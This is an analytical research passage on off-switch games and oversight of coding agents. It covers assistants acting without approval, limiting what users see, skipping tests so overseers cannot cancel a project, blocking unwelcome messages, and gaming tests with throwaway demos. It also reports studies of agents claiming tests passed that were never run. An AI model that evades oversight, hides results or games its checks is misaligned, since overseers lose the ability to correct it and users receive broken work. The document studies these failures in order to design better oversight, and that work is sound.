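Research on AI systems that resist oversight has mostly studied expected-utility maximisers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what she values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

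*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks her utility from it is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, she approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, he does nothing and gets 0. Asking is worth 18 on average.

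Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person decides rationally, waiting for the decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

The result that waiting is never worse doesn't require expected utility. Whatever Alice's tastes are, asking gives Rob the value of the hotel or 0, whichever is higher. An agent that respects weak dominance will therefore value asking at least as much as booking or doing nothing. If Rob squared his chances like the card agent, he would value booking at about −6.7 and asking at 7.2, so he would ask. Violating independence causes trouble only if Alice's answer would leave Rob facing a gamble, as a blue card does for the card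 agent.

A threshold satisficer wouldn't have to refuse information either, but it might not ask for it. If Rob's threshold is 10 or less, booking without asking is already acceptable, so he lacks the maximiser's reason to ask. If his threshold is between 10 and 18, only asking is acceptable.

An expected-utility maximiser has a reason to bypass the human if it thinks she may decide badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Even a small chance of error can be enough. Suppose Rob thinks that Alice's utility from the hotel lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference. Neth shows that if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

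Rob still has no objection to hearing Alice's opinion. If her answer is misleading 2% of the time and he must obey it, asking is worth about 39.7. If he can decide for himself after hearing it, asking is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because he would book regardless of her answer. Neth concludes that an agent may want to learn without being willing to defer, because deferring also means giving up some of its options. An expected-utility maximiser may listen and then ignore the answer, but the coding agent would rather not hear it.

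Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot can learn what a human values from another source, it may disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that the robot's deference depends on the "information architecture" as well as on how well calibrated the robot is.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and her assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the user and the assistant both want the highest payoff.

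| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the assistant shares the user's goals and the user is perfectly rational, it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without her approval.

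If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, although the user gets fewer chances to stop the assistant. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send one more kind of message can make it wait less often.

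The assistant may also have a reason to limit what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user choosing a version of a software package from a list. The assistant knows which versions will work but can't tell her, so it does best by removing the others from the list. Considered as a single action, the removal takes information away from her. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can tell from the shortened list which versions work.

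An assistant also has reason to withhold information from a user who makes mistakes. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a long manual page shows which of two settings is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The better setting is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. If the user picks the wrong setting more often when the difference looks small, she can average about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant that wants the best for her gives her the summary.

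The same motive can lead an assistant to reveal errors. Suppose it is installing software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, she does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation worked and averages 0.5, so the assistant turns logging on.

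An expected-utility maximiser can also have a reason to avoid information if others will react to what it knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system tries to protect a defender from an attacker. Once the attacker knows that the system can see whether the defender is strong, the attacker treats silence as a sign of weakness. The system would then have to announce strength whenever the defender is strong, so its silence would expose a weak defender. The system would do better if it could commit to saying nothing.

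### Finding out why a check is missing

Overseers can often see that an agent didn't run a check. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels the strongest check each agent ran, from relevant tests down to "no check", and records whether it stopped without verifying its work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), however, monitoring tools show developers an agent's tool calls and intermediate decisions, but developers seldom turn what they notice into automatic tests.

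Overseers can't tell from a missing check why an agent skipped it, because an expected-utility maximiser can produce the same log as the coding agent. Suppose the maximiser's overseers read the log and cancel the project if a test fails, and a cancelled project scores 0. Testing then averages 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, less than the 0.84 the maximiser expects without testing, so it skips the test to keep the overseers from learning the result. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this case because people other than the agent act on the result.

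One way to distinguish the two is to let the agent run the test with a guarantee that nobody else will see the result or cancel the project because of it.

| | Coding agent with threshold 0.80 | Maximiser that expects cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers see the result | Skips the test | Skips the test |
| Only the agent sees the result | Skips the test | Runs the test |

A private test is worth 0.06 to the maximiser, provided that it can still stop and ask without risking cancellation. Offering private tests is useful for diagnosis, but overseers wouldn't want to keep results private in normal use because they want the information themselves. An agent might also not believe that the results will stay private.

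Trained models may skip tests for more ordinary reasons. On one task in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ran tests 9.2 times on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 times. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its own demonstration program in every trial and Gemini Flash never did. These differences look like habits from training. The coding agent would object only to the reliable test, whereas a model that simply doesn't test would skip reliable and unreliable tests alike and wouldn't build more carefully because it had skipped one.

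In the closest published argument to this one, Neth argues that AI agents that violate independence, or are unsure they will update correctly, may decline to learn what people want and so may not defer to them. He adds that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. His argument is therefore conditional, and so is the coding example, which applies the definition of a threshold satisficer to invented scores. The example doesn't show that any trained model is a threshold satisficer, and the language models that always accepted a free inspection with no obligations gave no sign of being one. An agent programmed to stop at the first plan whose estimated score is good enough would be closer to a threshold satisficer.

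### Making checks compulsory

Overseers could require the coding agent to run the test, but the agent would then follow the plan it would otherwise avoid. In four projects out of five, the user would get a quick build that scores 0.8 instead of a thorough one that scores 1.0. In the fifth, she would get a question that scores 0.5 instead of a broken build that scores 0.2. The average score would fall by 0.10.

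Requiring the test may still be a good trade, because the score may understate the harm from a broken build that nobody has noticed. The requirement is better for the user if this harm is more than 0.5 greater than the score counts it to be. That is likely for a program that handles payments, for example, but unlikely for a rough prototype.

A testing requirement also has to cover the version that the agent submits. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that could submit its code as long as its most recent run had ended without an error. Nothing ensured that it submitted the version it had tested, and the agent accounted for 14 of the 15 recorded failures of this kind. The researchers fixed the problem by having a separate tester agent run the tests and decide whether to submit.

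Agents may also try to pass the check at the expense of the task. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents that could run the tests passed them by copying the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, while the library the user had asked for was missing or unused. A threshold satisficer could do this without intending to deceive, if its score came from the tests and the demonstration reached the threshold.

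If tests are expensive, overseers can require them only where they are likely to matter. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) looks for a rule that makes an agent seek support as rarely as possible, while limiting how often it goes without support that would have helped. Someone other than the coding agent would have to estimate when a test would help, because the agent calculates that the test lowers its expected score.

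Instructions take less work to add than enforced checks, and they can address either the information the agent gathers or the information it passes to the user. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex tells its model to run tests proactively, while the instructions captured from Anthropic's Claude Code emphasise reporting failed tests and skipped steps faithfully. If the agent never ran a test, only the rule about skipped steps helps, because the user then knows that the library is untested and can test it herself.

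### Delivering results without being asked

Overseers could run the test themselves and send the agent the result. If the result arrives before the agent starts building, this has the same effect as a compulsory test, and the average is 0.74. Reporting only failures doesn't help, because an agent that knows it would have heard about a failure can infer from silence that the library is compatible, and then it builds quickly. The agent would also have a reason to block the message or to start building before it arrived.

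Sending the result after the build is better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes a similar setting, where a coding agent that has missed a requirement receives an outside message that verification failed and gets one attempt at a repair. Suppose the satisficer expects such a message, and a repair would raise a failed build's score from 0.2 to 0.5. A thorough build is then worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 and a quick one 0.74, so only the thorough build is acceptable. The user gets the same average score as with a maximiser, and the agent has no reason to block the message.

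The timing works because the agent has to choose how carefully to build before it learns that less care would have been enough. The agent doesn't have to keep any commitment. But some work is wasted, and the method suits only mistakes that someone can still repair. An agent about to delete a database or send money needs to learn of any problem before it acts.

It also doesn't work for an agent that must never let its expected score fall below its threshold. That agent accepts an untested build with an expected score of 0.84, and there is a 20% chance that the message will lower the expected score to 0.5. The agent would try to block the message, even though the message would raise the score on average. Overseers would need a channel that such an agent can't close.

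### Judging whole plans against the threshold

The designer could instead have the agent compare complete plans with its threshold, choose one, and carry it out. The plan to test, then build thoroughly after a pass or ask after a failure, is worth 0.90. The agent no longer has to reject the test because of what it would do later.

With a threshold of 0.80, however, building thoroughly without testing is also acceptable, so the agent might still skip the test. The designer could add a tie-breaking rule that favours plans with more checks, or raise the threshold to 0.85, where only the plan with the test is acceptable. But raising the threshold makes the agent behave more like a maximiser, which the designer may have been trying to avoid by building a satisficer.

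Comparing every plan is also impractical for long tasks because, as LaValle noted, there are too many. The agent would have to plan for a few important results and decide the rest as it went along, and it could still avoid information at those later decisions.

Commitment to a plan can itself interfere with oversight, because a resolute agent may keep following its plan after receiving an instruction that the plan didn't cover. The designer would have to limit the commitment to how the agent uses its test results, and leave the overseers free to change or stop the plan at any point.
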